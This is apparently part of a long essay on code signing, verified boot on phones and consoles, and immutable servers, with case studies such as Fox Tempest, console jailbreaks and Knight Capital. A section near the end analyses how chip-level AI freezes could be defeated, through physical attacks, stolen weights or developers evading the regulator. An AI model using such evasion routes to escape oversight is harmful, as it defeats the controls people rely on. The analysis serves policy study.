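SolarWinds was an unusually sophisticated attack. Kim and colleagues made the first systematic study of ordinary signed malware, using reports from Symantec's antivirus software. Only about one in 67 of the files the software had detected carried any signature. The researchers then discarded adware and similar nuisances and kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products had flagged, which left 325 pieces of signed malware.

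Of the 325 signed malware samples, 136 had malformed signatures, most of them apparently copied from other programs. A copied signature fails the Windows check because its signed hash belongs to a different file. The other 189 samples had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates, so the signers had access to the private keys. The researchers judged that attackers had probably compromised 72 of the certificates, because these were also used to sign legitimate programs. Certificate authorities had issued most of the rest to impostors or shell companies.

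All 111 certificates had expired, yet 109 of the files still passed signature checks. Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the certificates. The researchers emailed 23 publishers whose keys seemed to be stolen. Eight replied, and five of them had not known about the apparent theft.

*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 3,216,113 signed malicious files and 43,286 abused certificates. "Malicious" is a broad label here, since more than half of the files are what the security industry calls potentially unwanted programs, such as adware, rather than clear malware such as ransomware.

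| Signature on the file | Clear malware | Unwanted programs |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed, or doesn't match the file | 1,092,762 | 194,353 |
| Certificate from an authority Windows doesn't accept | 9,872 | 5,163 |
| Certificate from a public authority | 228,206 | 1,685,767 |

Files in the first two rows fail the Windows check. Files in the last row can pass it, and Windows then shows the user the same message as for legitimate software. About 83% of the clear malware therefore had a signature that would fail, while 89% of the unwanted programs had a certificate from a public authority. One likely reason is that adware makers are often real companies that can apply for certificates under their own names.

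Public certificate authorities had revoked 2,072 (17.56%) of their 11,797 certificates that were used to sign clear malware. The rate in the 2017 study was 24%, but the difference doesn't show that authorities have become worse at revoking certificates. The earlier study had only 111 certificates, so chance alone could have put its rate anywhere from about 16% to 32%, and the two teams also collected their files differently. When Zhao and colleagues ran Microsoft's verification tool on the 228,206 malware files with public certificates, 91,346 still passed.

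Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because abuse has to be noticed before anyone can revoke a certificate for it. Malware was first detected on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, an average of 51 days after it was signed. For malware signed with stolen keys, the average was 66 days. Most stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless programs after the theft, which suggests that their owners hadn't noticed it.

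Certificate authorities also make mistakes after they notice abuse. Of 1,354 revoked certificates whose malware had timestamps, authorities set the revocation date too late for 322, so some of the malicious signatures stayed valid. Abusers also often reapply under slight variations of one company name. In one group of 18 certificates, the authority Sectigo revoked the first two, but the same applicant then obtained 16 more. Sectigo eventually revoked only seven of those.

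Other certificates can no longer be revoked. A revocation list must be signed to prevent forgery, and Windows expects the signature to come from the certificate that issued the developer's certificate. When that issuing certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy its key. Nobody can then add entries to the list, but a timestamp keeps the malware's signature valid. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates". They found that 3,789 of the 9,725 abused but unrevoked certificates met the conditions for this, and a major authority confirmed that it couldn't revoke one they had reported. The number will grow as more issuing certificates expire.

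Both studies covered only malware that antivirus products had caught, so they probably miss the most careful attackers. Certificate authorities rarely publish a useful reason for a revocation. For 97% of the public certificates in the larger study, the researchers couldn't tell whether the abuser had stolen a key, stolen an identity or made up an identity.

### Fox Tempest and 72-hour certificates

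If revocation is slow and unreliable, certificate authorities can issue certificates that expire sooner. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), a rule change from the industry body that sets standards for certificates, cut the maximum lifetime from 39 months to 460 days, starting in March 2026. Microsoft had proposed the change. Its own signing service, now called Artifact Signing, renews a developer's certificate every day, and each certificate is valid for only 72 hours.

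Microsoft's *Trusted Signing certificate management* gives a good reason for this design, which is that a revocation can cover as little as one day. If SolarWinds had used daily certificates, the authority could have revoked only those that signed the backdoored updates, without affecting most of the company's other products. A stolen key would also stop being useful within three days.

Microsoft's record also looked strong. In Zhao and colleagues' data, which end in 2024, Microsoft accounted for a much smaller share of abused certificates than of legitimate ones. The researchers suggested that it might be very effective at preventing abuse.

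In May 2025 a criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest began selling signatures from this service. Customers uploaded malware and received it back with a valid signature. The group had to pass Microsoft's identity checks to get the certificates, and Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. The group set up hundreds of accounts and created more than a thousand certificates.

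Fox Tempest's customers paid thousands of dollars to have their malware signed. They included ransomware groups, some of which disguised their malware as familiar programs such as Microsoft Teams. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* reports millions of dollars in proceeds and thousands of infected machines. In May 2026 Microsoft announced a lawsuit against the group, seized its website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. By then Microsoft had revoked over a thousand certificates. The group tried to move its customers to another signing service.

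The 72-hour limit gave little protection because the attackers had a false identity rather than a stolen key that would soon expire, and the service automatically renews certificates for anyone whose identity it has accepted. Abusers of this kind don't seem to mind short lifetimes in general. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of the certificates that impostors and shell companies had obtained directly from authorities lasted one year, compared with 29% of those on harmless software. One-year certificates cost less, and an abuser expects to lose the certificate anyway.

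Timestamps weaken the remedy further. An answer on a Microsoft support page, *azure Trusted Signing short lived certificate*, advises developers to add a timestamp so that customers can keep using a program after its three-day certificate expires. Malware can have a timestamp too, so if it takes the average 51 days to detect, the authority still has to revoke a certificate that expired 48 days earlier. Refusing timestamps would solve this, but honest programs would also stop passing signature checks within three days. Daily certificates still improve protection against stolen keys and make revocation much less destructive. To stop a group like Fox Tempest, an authority needs better identity checks and has to notice misuse sooner.

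### What signing achieved and what it costs

Code signing has made attacks harder. Anyone who altered a finished Orion update would have broken its signature, so the SolarWinds attackers had to get into the build system and stay hidden there for months. Fox Tempest's prices are also good evidence that a valid signature is hard to get. Microsoft contrasts them with those of RedVDS, which rented computers to criminals for as little as $24 a month. But ransomware groups can afford a few thousand dollars, so signing keeps out poorly funded attackers better than rich ones.

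A signature can also help malware evade antivirus products, which often skip signed files to save time. Kim and colleagues added copied signatures to known ransomware. Windows would have rejected these signatures, but 34 products missed at least one sample that they had detected without the signature.

Honest developers bear much of the burden. Zhao and colleagues list DigiCert's standard certificate at $539 for one year or $1,536 for three. Industry rules also require developers to keep their keys on certified hardware, unless they use a cloud service that does it for them. The programmer Scott Hanselman spent an hour getting Microsoft's cloud service to work and called it less of a hassle than the alternatives but "still non-trivial". Higher prices don't seem to keep abusers away. Across the ten largest authorities, Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between the price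 of an authority's certificates and how many of them abusers had used, though ten authorities are too few to rule one out.

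## Verified boot on phones and game consoles

Phones and game consoles enforce signatures more strictly than Windows does. They use verified boot, in which each start-up stage checks the signature of the next before running it, so a device with altered system software may not start at all. Enforcement is also harder than on Windows because the attacker is often the owner, who can take the device apart at home.

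### From the boot ROM to the running system

An attacker who can rewrite the program that checks signatures can simply remove the check. The sequence therefore has to begin with code that nobody can rewrite. On an iPhone this is the boot ROM, a small program that Apple fixes in the main chip during manufacture. Apple's platform security guide describes what happens next:

1. When the owner turns the phone on, the processor immediately runs the boot ROM. Nothing checks this program.
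2. The boot ROM contains one of Apple's public keys. It uses the key to check the signature on iBoot, a larger start-up program, and then runs it.
3. iBoot checks Apple's signature on the kernel, the core of the operating system, and runs that.

The phone never holds the private key, so someone who takes the chip apart and reads everything in it still can't sign new software.

Android phones work in much the same way. The Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot* describes a chain that starts in hardware and extends past the kernel to the partitions, or sections of storage, that hold the rest of the system. These can take up several gigabytes, and hashing all of that at every start would be slow, so Android uses a tree of hashes.

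A 4-gigabyte partition, for example, contains 1,048,576 blocks of 4 kilobytes. The manufacturer hashes each block, packs the hashes 128 at a time into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until a single hash remains, which it signs. When the phone reads a block, it recomputes only four hashes, one for each level of the tree, and compares the last with the signed value. If they differ, Android doesn't use the data and enters an error state, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*.

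Google tightened verified boot on Android over several years. Android 4.4 introduced it in 2013, but a phone with corrupted software would still start after warning its owner. Android Open Source Project documentation dates strict enforcement to Android 7.0, which came out in 2016.

All of these checks concern stored files. A program can have a valid signature and still contain a bug that lets an attacker take control once it is running. Many jailbreaks, which remove a manufacturer's limits on what a device can run, use such bugs. On Android, jailbreaking is usually called rooting, after "root", the account with full control.

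### Refusing old versions

Suppose version 7 of a phone's software repairs a serious flaw in version 6. The manufacturer's signature on version 6 is still valid. The Android Open Source Project warns that an attacker who briefly controls the phone could reinstall the old version, use its flaw to take permanent control, and turn off updates.

Anti-rollback protection prevents this with a counter. The phone uses tamper-evident storage to record the newest version it has run, and it refuses to start anything older. Once the counter reads 7, version 6 won't start, even with a valid signature. The phone holds this record itself, whereas withdrawing approval on Windows depends on a revocation list reaching the computer. XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie* reports that Google made the feature compulsory for new phones starting with Pie,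 released in 2018.

Some phones store the counter in fuses, tiny links in the chip that nobody can restore once they are burned. This is very secure, but a manufacturer that releases a faulty update can't return its customers to the previous one. Copperhead, which develops a hardened version of Android, says a more common weakness is that manufacturers are reluctant to raise the counter at all, because they may want to test old releases. Unless they raise it, the counter doesn't block any old releases.

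Apple relies on its servers instead. Before installing system software, an iPhone requests a signature from Apple that is specific to that phone, and Apple stops issuing signatures for old versions soon after it releases new ones.

### Who may approve a change

Only Apple can approve an iPhone's operating system. On Android phones, the manufacturer decides whether owners can also approve one. Google's Pixel phones let most owners unlock the boot loader, which corresponds to iBoot. The phone first erases all personal data, so that a thief can't read it by unlocking the phone, and from then on shows a warning at every start. The owner can install a different operating system, register a new key for it and lock the phone again, so that verified boot protects the new system.

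The same mechanism can therefore enforce the manufacturer's decisions or the owner's. Unlocking also limits how strict the rest of the design can be. Copperhead notes that fuses are hard to combine with unlocking because owners who try other systems often need to go back to earlier versions.

### How long the devices held out

Hackers find flaws in most devices, and manufacturers fix many of these flaws within weeks. A lasting defeat is one that the manufacturer can't fully fix on devices it has already sold.

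| Device | Release | First lasting defeat | Years between | Class of flaw | Could an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | 2002 | Under 1 | Coding errors in the boot ROM | No |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | 4.1 | Private signing key recovered | Only partly |
| iPhone 4S to iPhone X | October 2011 to November 2017 | September 2019 | 1.9 to 8.0 | Boot ROM flaw | No |
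| Xbox One, original model | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12.3 | Physical fault attack on the boot ROM | No |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1.1 | Boot ROM flaw | No |
| iPhone XS, XR and 11 | September 2018 to September 2019 | June 2026 | 6.7 to 7.7 | Boot ROM and USB hardware flaws | No |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | None, but a jailbreak in September 2026 covered almost all firmware | 5.9 to that jailbreak | Software flaw | Yes, if the owner installs it |
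| Switch 2 | June 2025 | None, but a temporary jailbreak in October 2026 | 1.4 to that jailbreak | Software flaw | Yes |
| iPhone Duo | October 2026 | None, but a private jailbreak within hours | 0 to that jailbreak | Undisclosed | Unknown |

Most lasting defeats of verified boot come from flaws in the boot ROM. Manufacturers make the ROM permanent so that attackers can't change it, but then manufacturers can't fix it either. Keeping the code short helps but isn't always enough. Coding Horror's *How to fit three bugs in 512 bytes of security code* describes how attackers defeated the first Xbox's security, largely because of mistakes in a 512-byte boot ROM program.

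After a hacker published the 2019 iPhone flaw, Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) urged journalists, activists and politicians to switch to a phone with Apple's A12 chip or a later one. Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which had the flaw. In June 2026 the research firm Paradigm Shift published a different boot ROM flaw, which affects the A12 and its successor, the A13. SecurityWeek reports that no software update can repair it. Apple World Today's *Security research firm Paradigm Shift details new BootROM vulnerability* (2026) says that chips from the A14 onwards are safe. The 2019 advice was sensible, but nobody outside Apple could have known then that the recommended chips also had a permanent flaw.

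Both flaws have limits. The 2026 attack requires a USB connection to the phone, so it doesn't work over the internet. MacRumors (2026) reports that it doesn't directly affect the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the phone's encryption keys, although it makes attacks on that processor easier. Apple could no longer repair the flaw, but keeping the keys behind a second barrier limited the damage.

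Signing keys can be a single point of failure too. Sony generated signatures for the PlayStation 3 incorrectly, and in December 2010 a group called fail0verflow announced that it could calculate the private keys from those signatures. Anyone with the keys could sign software that the console would accept as Sony's own. Sony used new keys for later software, but millions of consoles and games already depended on the old ones.

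The PlayStation 5 leak at the end of 2025 was less serious, although it also involved keys that Sony can't change. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that Sony burns these keys into the chip, so it can replace them only in future consoles. Hackers could use the leaked keys to decrypt and study the boot loader. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* says that the leak made future attacks easier but didn't allow an immediate jailbreak.

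The latest console jailbreaks did not attack the boot ROM. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* describes Relapse, a jailbreak released in September 2026 that takes less than a minute and worked on all firmware except what Sony had released a couple of weeks earlier. Most consoles on sale still had older firmware. Sony issued more updates in October, but Harper (2026) reported in *Sony Patches PS5 Again* that hackers were breaking new versions nearly as fast as Sony could release them.

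Nintendo did better. In October 2026 the security researcher Sammy Hajhamid jailbroke the Switch 2 with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He started from a flaw in SmileBASIC 4, a programming app that Nintendo sold in its own shop. The jailbreak disappears when the owner switches the console off (Doolan, 2026, *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*). When the console starts again, it runs its usual checks on software that is still intact. Nintendo withdrew the app and repaired the system flaw 19 days after the announcement. SmileBASIC still has its bug, but an attacker can no longer use it to reach the rest of the console.

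In the Switch 2 case, verified boot worked as designed and removed the attacker at every restart. The case also shows its main limit, which is that it could do nothing about an approved program that misbehaved between restarts.

### Time, ownership and motive

The Xbox One is the best evidence that a manufacturer can keep owners out for a long time. Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, gave a talk in 2019 on how his team had protected it compared with earlier models (Pure Xbox, 2026). The researcher Markus Gaasedelen finally broke it by interfering with the chip's voltage supply. Even flawless boot code might not have prevented this, since such interference can make a chip execute instructions incorrectly. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original model and is too complex for widespread use.

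Surviving twelve years is still weaker evidence of good design than it appears. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each year of finding a permanent flaw in a console. The chance that it survives twelve years is 0.9¹², or about 28%, so among a handful of similar consoles, one would probably last that long by luck. The manufacturer has to finish the boot ROM before the first sale, while attackers can keep trying, with improving tools, for as long as working consoles exist. Once one of them publishes a software method that works, everyone else can copy it.

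Attackers also need a reason to spend years on a machine. Some want free games. Others, often the more skilled, want to run their own software, and a manufacturer can satisfy them without giving up its checks. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, so open-source programmers had little reason to attack it, and many worked on the Xbox instead. The PlayStation 3 also ran Linux until Sony removed the option in April 2010. The fail0verflow group, which recovered the signing keys that December, argued that the console had lasted so long because hobbyists had no need to break it while it ran Linux.

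This complicates the Xbox One's record. From 2016 Microsoft let owners switch an ordinary console into a developer mode and run their own programs. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”* also points out that the console sold rather poorly, which made it a less rewarding target for pirates. The difficulty of the eventual attack shows that Microsoft's engineering was very good, but nobody can tell how long the console would have resisted attack if it had been as popular as the PlayStation and closed to hobbyists.

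### Whether jailbreaking has declined

Jailbreaking an iPhone used to be common. In 2007 it was the only way to install third-party programs, because Apple hadn't yet opened the App Store, according to MacTechNews' *Erster Jailbreak für iOS 26 erschienen*. Public jailbreaks for current iPhones are now scarce. TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch* describes Dopamine 3.0, released in August 2026. It supports only the first two releases of iOS 26, and only on A12 and A13 chips. On A14 to A17 chips, it works only up to iOS 17.3.1, from early 2024. It therefore doesn't work on a recent, fully updated iPhone.

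Stronger checks explain part of this, but they haven't made new iPhones unbreakable. In October 2026 the security firm Calif jailbroke the iPhone Duo within hours of its launch, according to GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026). Calif released no public tool. A count of public jailbreaks includes only those that hackers choose to release, and hackers now have good reasons to keep their discoveries private. In October 2025 Apple raised its top reward for reporting a chain of flaws to $2 million. Companies that supply governments with spyware also pay large sums. A hacker who publishes a jailbreak gives up that money, and Apple soon repairs the flaw.

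The PlayStation 5 offers a small example of how rewards affect the publication of security flaws. In September 2026 a hacker known as Jordy reported two flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes. Parreno (2026) writes in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* that HackerOne refused to pay because someone else had already reported the flaws. Jordy then announced that a public jailbreak was coming.

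Demand has fallen too, at least for phones. Apple has copied many of the features people once jailbroke their phones to get, and Bada (2026) asks in *La renaissance du jailbreak* who still needs a jailbreak now that European rules have partly opened the iPhone. Console owners who want free games have no comparable alternative, and console jailbreaking shows no sign of decline. The PlayStation 5, Switch 2 and Xbox One all had major security breaks in 2026.

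Better protection has probably made iPhone jailbreaking a job for specialists, who rarely publish their work because they can sell their exploits and fewer people want jailbreaks. The evidence can't separate these causes precisely, since exploits also sell for more when the phone is harder to break into. It does rule out the idea that jailbreaks are rarer simply because the protection can no longer be broken.

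AI may also change how much skill the work requires. Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, cautions that the Switch 2 jailbreak is not a one-click hack, and Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, notes that it can't run copied games. But almost all of the time spans in the table date from when people had to find these flaws without AI, so they are likely to be too optimistic for devices on sale now.

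### What owners give up

A locked device depends on its manufacturer for as long as it lasts. When the company stops signing updates, nobody else can repair a newly discovered flaw, even if volunteers have written a good fix. The owner of an unlockable Android phone can often install a system that volunteers maintain, but the owner of an old iPhone can only keep using software with known flaws or buy another phone. The owner also cannot easily reuse the old iPhone for other purposes, such as a small home server, although its hardware is powerful enough.

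Repairs can also require the manufacturer's permission. The detachable disc drive on newer PlayStation 5 models has to be paired with the console over the internet before it will play anything. If Sony closes the pairing service, a replacement drive may be useless in a console that otherwise works.

Measures against jailbreaks also harm some honest users. When Nintendo removed SmileBASIC 4, new customers could no longer get the teaching program and its developer lost income. Sony now requires recent firmware for online play, so PlayStation 5 owners have to choose between running their own software and playing with friends, as Frank (2026) describes in *PS5-Jailbreak oder PSN?*. The requirement is effective because the online service runs on Sony's computers, which console owners can't take apart.

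### AI chips and guarded data centres

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers propose building similar checks into the chips that train and run AI models. A secure module on each chip could stop it from working without a valid licence. They cite the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised apps, as evidence that much of the technology already exists. But they accept that it would need to become more secure before governments could rely on it against determined opponents with physical access to the chips.

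The console attacks are a reason to take that qualification seriously. A physical attack like the one on the Xbox One has to be repeated on every machine, which makes little sense for a console worth a few hundred dollars. An AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a government that has smuggled in several thousand of them could afford a laboratory to unlock them one at a time. If the flaw were in the boot ROM, the regulator couldn't repair it remotely and would have to recall the chips from the people who wanted to keep them unlocked.

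Approving workloads is also harder than approving games. A console maker signs a finished game and perhaps a few updates, while AI developers change their training code constantly. A regulator could sign every change, which would be extremely slow, or approve a general-purpose program that can run many different models. Verifying that general-purpose program would reveal little about the model it runs.

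Sony can also tolerate some jailbroken consoles, because it still earns money from the others. A freeze meant to stop the spread of unapproved AI variants has much less room for failure, because a single group of unlocked chips might be enough to start copying those variants.

A model in its developer's guarded data centre is much easier to protect from its users than a phone or console, because most of the methods that defeated those devices can't be used over the internet. Users send the model text and receive answers, but they never hold the chip, so they can't disturb its voltage or keep an old version after the developer has withdrawn it. The developer can also watch for attacks, block accounts and replace a machine that has a faulty boot ROM.

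This advantage disappears if the freeze is supposed to restrain the developer. Like a console owner, the developer has physical possession of the hardware and plenty of time, but it also has far more money. A regulator would need its own inspectors or hardware on site. Theft is a further problem, because an unencrypted weights file isn't tied to a particular machine. A thief can run a copy on any sufficiently powerful computer, and that computer's verified boot, if it has any, will enforce whatever the thief has approved.

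## Knight Capital and servers that are replaced, not changed

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of eight servers was still running an old version of a program. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

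The eight servers took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to stock exchanges. Their software still contained Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete, and didn't retest it.

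Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one server.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept trading long after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It eventually lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading.

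While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders were still arriving with the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Reverting to the previous version is a standard remedy for a bad release, but Knight's previous version was safe only while nobody used the flag. The losses brought Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

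### Why nobody noticed the eighth server

Knight never compared the code on the eight servers. It had no written procedure for installing code and didn't require a second technician to check the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident. Comparing a hash of the program on each server would have been a sufficient check.

The protections that phones and consoles use wouldn't have helped. The old program was genuine Knight software, so it would have passed a signature check. An anti-rollback counter would have allowed it too, because the eighth server had never run the new version.

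Knight also missed a warning. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't set these messages up as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. Once trading began, no automatic control compared the orders leaving the servers with the orders coming in.

### Drift and snowflakes

Knight's servers diverged because of a single missed step, but machines more often diverge gradually through small, unrecorded changes. Engineers call this configuration drift. *Phoenix Server* (2012), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, warns that drift leads to "snowflake servers", each unique and hard to reproduce.

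Chad Fowler, an engineer at the company behind the to-do app Wunderlist, described how this happens in *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (2013). During an outage, someone edits a settings file by hand and promises to record the change later. Someone else schedules an important task that only they know about. Eventually the team is afraid to update or replace the server because nobody knows everything it does.

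Many of these edits are reasonable when people make them. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews at a major cloud provider, where engineers bypassed the official process to repair an outage quickly, try out performance settings, or switch on extra logging while tracing a fault. Drift began when nobody copied the change into the official record afterwards.

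*Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) cites an estimate that two-thirds of organisations see measurable drift every week. The estimate comes from Firefly, which sells software for tracking drift, so it may be too high.

### Restoring a declared configuration

One remedy is to write down how a server should be set up and have software enforce it. Puppet, Chef and CFEngine all work roughly like this:

1. Engineers write a declaration, such as "version 2.4 of the web server, listening on port 443".
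2. The tool compares each server with the declaration at regular intervals, perhaps every hour.
3. It corrects whatever doesn't match, including edits that people made by hand.

The tool checks only what the declaration mentions. Suppose an engineer upgrades an image-processing library on one server by hand. If the declaration covers only the web server and its port, the tool will find both correct and leave the upgrade in place, however often it runs.

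*Configuration Synchronization* (2013), also on Martin Fowler's site, explains why teams can't declare every part of a server's configuration. A server has too many parts, and each new entry may interact with the others. Software packages also install further packages that nobody listed. Unwanted files are even harder to manage, because engineers have to name each one before the configuration tool will remove it. Most teams therefore concentrate on the 5 to 20% of the system that matters most to them and leave the rest at its default settings.

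Cloud services have a similar gap. Terraform, the leading tool for declaring cloud resources, can detect changes to a server it already manages. But as Yang and colleagues point out, it can't discover a server that someone created outside Terraform. It can also undo a good emergency repair the next time it runs, if nobody has added the repair to the declaration.

Yang and colleagues built an AI system that reads the cloud provider's logs and updates the declaration to match. Across 372 test cases, its first attempt was correct 80% of the time on average, compared with 49% for an ordinary AI agent. Such updates keep the declaration accurate, but they would undermine a freeze unless somebody reviewed each one, because unapproved changes would become part of the baseline.

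### Replacing the whole server

*Phoenix Server* recommended regularly destroying servers and rebuilding them from scratch, so that unrecorded changes had little time to build up. In June 2013, *Immutable Server* went further and advised teams never to change a running server. Chad Fowler's post appeared ten days later, and O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits him with the now common name "immutable infrastructure".

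An update to an immutable server takes four steps:

1. Engineers change the base image, a file containing the operating system, the programs and most of the settings.
2. They run automated tests on it.
3. If the image passes, they start new servers from it.
4. They move the work to the new servers and destroy the old ones.

All servers now start with the same image-processing library, whether or not anyone declared it. If someone changes it on one machine, the change disappears when that machine is next replaced. Some teams also make hand edits much harder. One engineer quoted in *The Making of Cloud Applications* (2014) said his team no longer put the keys for remote login on its servers. Databases, logs and some settings stay outside the image because they have to survive the replacement.

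Knight could still have gone wrong with immutable servers, because the damage came from the eighth server, which nobody had changed. In InfoQ's *Virtual Panel on Immutable Infrastructure*, Mitchell Hashimoto, whose company makes tools for building images, warned that teams that leave old images running beside new ones can end up with more divergence than before. Knight's mismatch would at least have been easier to find, because each server would have had a single image version to check. But reinstalling the previous image would still have brought Power Peg back.

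Mark Burgess, the founder of CFEngine, made a more basic objection on the same panel. He considers "immutable" a misnomer because a server's state depends on much more than its image. The server gets its network address after it starts, then runs programs and responds to events. He also compared prepared images to microwave dinners, because it is hard to see what is in them. Burgess and Hashimoto were both promoting their own companies' approaches. Burgess is right about the word, but replacing servers does stop hand edits to installed software from accumulating, which was Chad Fowler's complaint.

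### Containers and NixOS

Containers have made this practice routine. A team builds one image and runs as many copies as it wants. Stitch Fix's *Embracing Immutable Server Pattern Deployment on AWS* (2016) gives containers as an example of the approach. The clothing company adopted the approach so that its teams could release software themselves without causing chaos. Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many computers, can release an update by replacing the old containers, a few at a time, with containers started from the new image.

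An image label such as "latest" can refer to different images over time, so two machines that fetch it on different days may run different software. Naming the image by its hash prevents this.

NixOS replaces the system software without replacing the machine. The administrator describes the system in configuration files, Nix builds it in a read-only part of the disk, and the machine switches to the new version. Earlier versions stay available in the start-up menu. Because Nix builds the system from the files alone, the new system leaves out any program the administrator deletes from them. Puppet would need an explicit instruction to remove the program. Databases, logs and users' own files can still change.

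### How good the evidence is

Configuration errors cause many outages. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) includes an analysis of failure reports from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services in 2020. Nearly half of the reports gave no cause, but configuration errors were the most common cause given. For outages that affected several regions, they were the most common by a wide margin.

More recent surveys by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, had similar results. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) report that 41% of 122 respondents named configuration or change-management failures as a common cause of their major network outages. For outages in software and IT systems, the figure was 51% of 74 respondents. Respondents could choose up to three causes, and both samples are small.

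AI services have the same problem. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined serious incidents at Microsoft and traced 24.5% of them to configuration. In some of these, engineers set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed.

None of these studies measured how many failures immutable servers would prevent. A wrong setting in an approved image is also a configuration error, and replacing servers would spread it. People still make such mistakes with containers. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) sorts 2,613 posts from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, by kind of fault. The largest group, at 23.8%, concerned what users and programs had permission to do. The posts show which problems people ask for help with, but not how often those problems occur.

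Studies of drift are mostly small tests of detection tools. Bhagvanthakur made 62 deliberate changes to a test system with 847 cloud resources. Terraform's ordinary check caught all 62, but 34 of them were harmless automatic adjustments to the number of servers. A filter that ranked changes by severity cut the alerts to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes. That is 87.5%, although the paper gives 94%, and either figure is only a rough guide because there were so few security changes.

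*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on finding and diagnosing cloud faults. A standard agent completed 28% of the tasks, and a pair of agents that cross-checked their results completed 43.8%. Both used an open model from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

Many teams don't fully automate their servers. For *Mitigating Configuration Differences Between Development and Production Environments* (2025), Nazário, Bonifácio and Pinto interviewed 17 practitioners between 2021 and 2023, and ten described setting up infrastructure by hand. The researchers had looked for people with experience of automation, so manual work may be even more common on other teams.

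Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of immutable servers, declared configurations and hand edits on similar services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of roughly 1,800 studies, discusses only 11 empirical studies of failures, and these list faulty automation among the problems. Most support for immutable servers is practitioners' testimony. Chad Fowler based his post on four months of experience at one company, and Hashimoto said that returning to an earlier image had saved his company from serious problems a few times. The reasoning behind the practice is strong, because hand edits can't accumulate on servers that are replaced instead of changed, but how many outages this prevents is unknown.

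### What replacement costs

Even a one-line correction requires a new image and a new set of servers. If building and testing the image takes 50 minutes, and a team replaces 1,000 servers in batches of 50 at ten minutes per batch, the correction reaches the last server after just over four hours. The cloud company Akamai also lists as drawbacks the initial work of learning the tools and the possible expense of creating and destroying servers so often.

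The delay matters most in an emergency. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of incidents by changing code, because writing and fully releasing a fix took too long. They more often returned to an earlier version or improvised, for example by blocking a troublesome user. Those services didn't necessarily use immutable servers, but any team that has to rebuild an image before each repair will face the same pressure to find a faster workaround.

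Chad Fowler's compromise on the InfoQ panel was to allow an urgent edit to a running server and then mark that server for replacement. His team had done this by hand and found that it worked well. This approach limits how long an unapproved change can last, but the server isn't frozen in the meantime.

Copying one image to every server also changes how mistakes spread. Suppose a team updates 100 servers by hand, with a 1% chance of a mistake on each. The chance that at least one server ends up wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the team instead builds a single image with a 1% chance of a mistake, there is a 1% chance that all 100 servers are wrong, and otherwise none are. On average, one server is faulty either way. Testers have one image to check instead of 100 servers, but if they miss a fault, no healthy server is left to take over.

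Teams reduce this risk by replacing a few servers first and watching them before replacing the rest. This catches only faults that appear while the teams are watching. Knight also installed its new code in stages over several days, but the orders that activated Power Peg didn't arrive until 1 August.

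## CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and the changeable data around fixed code

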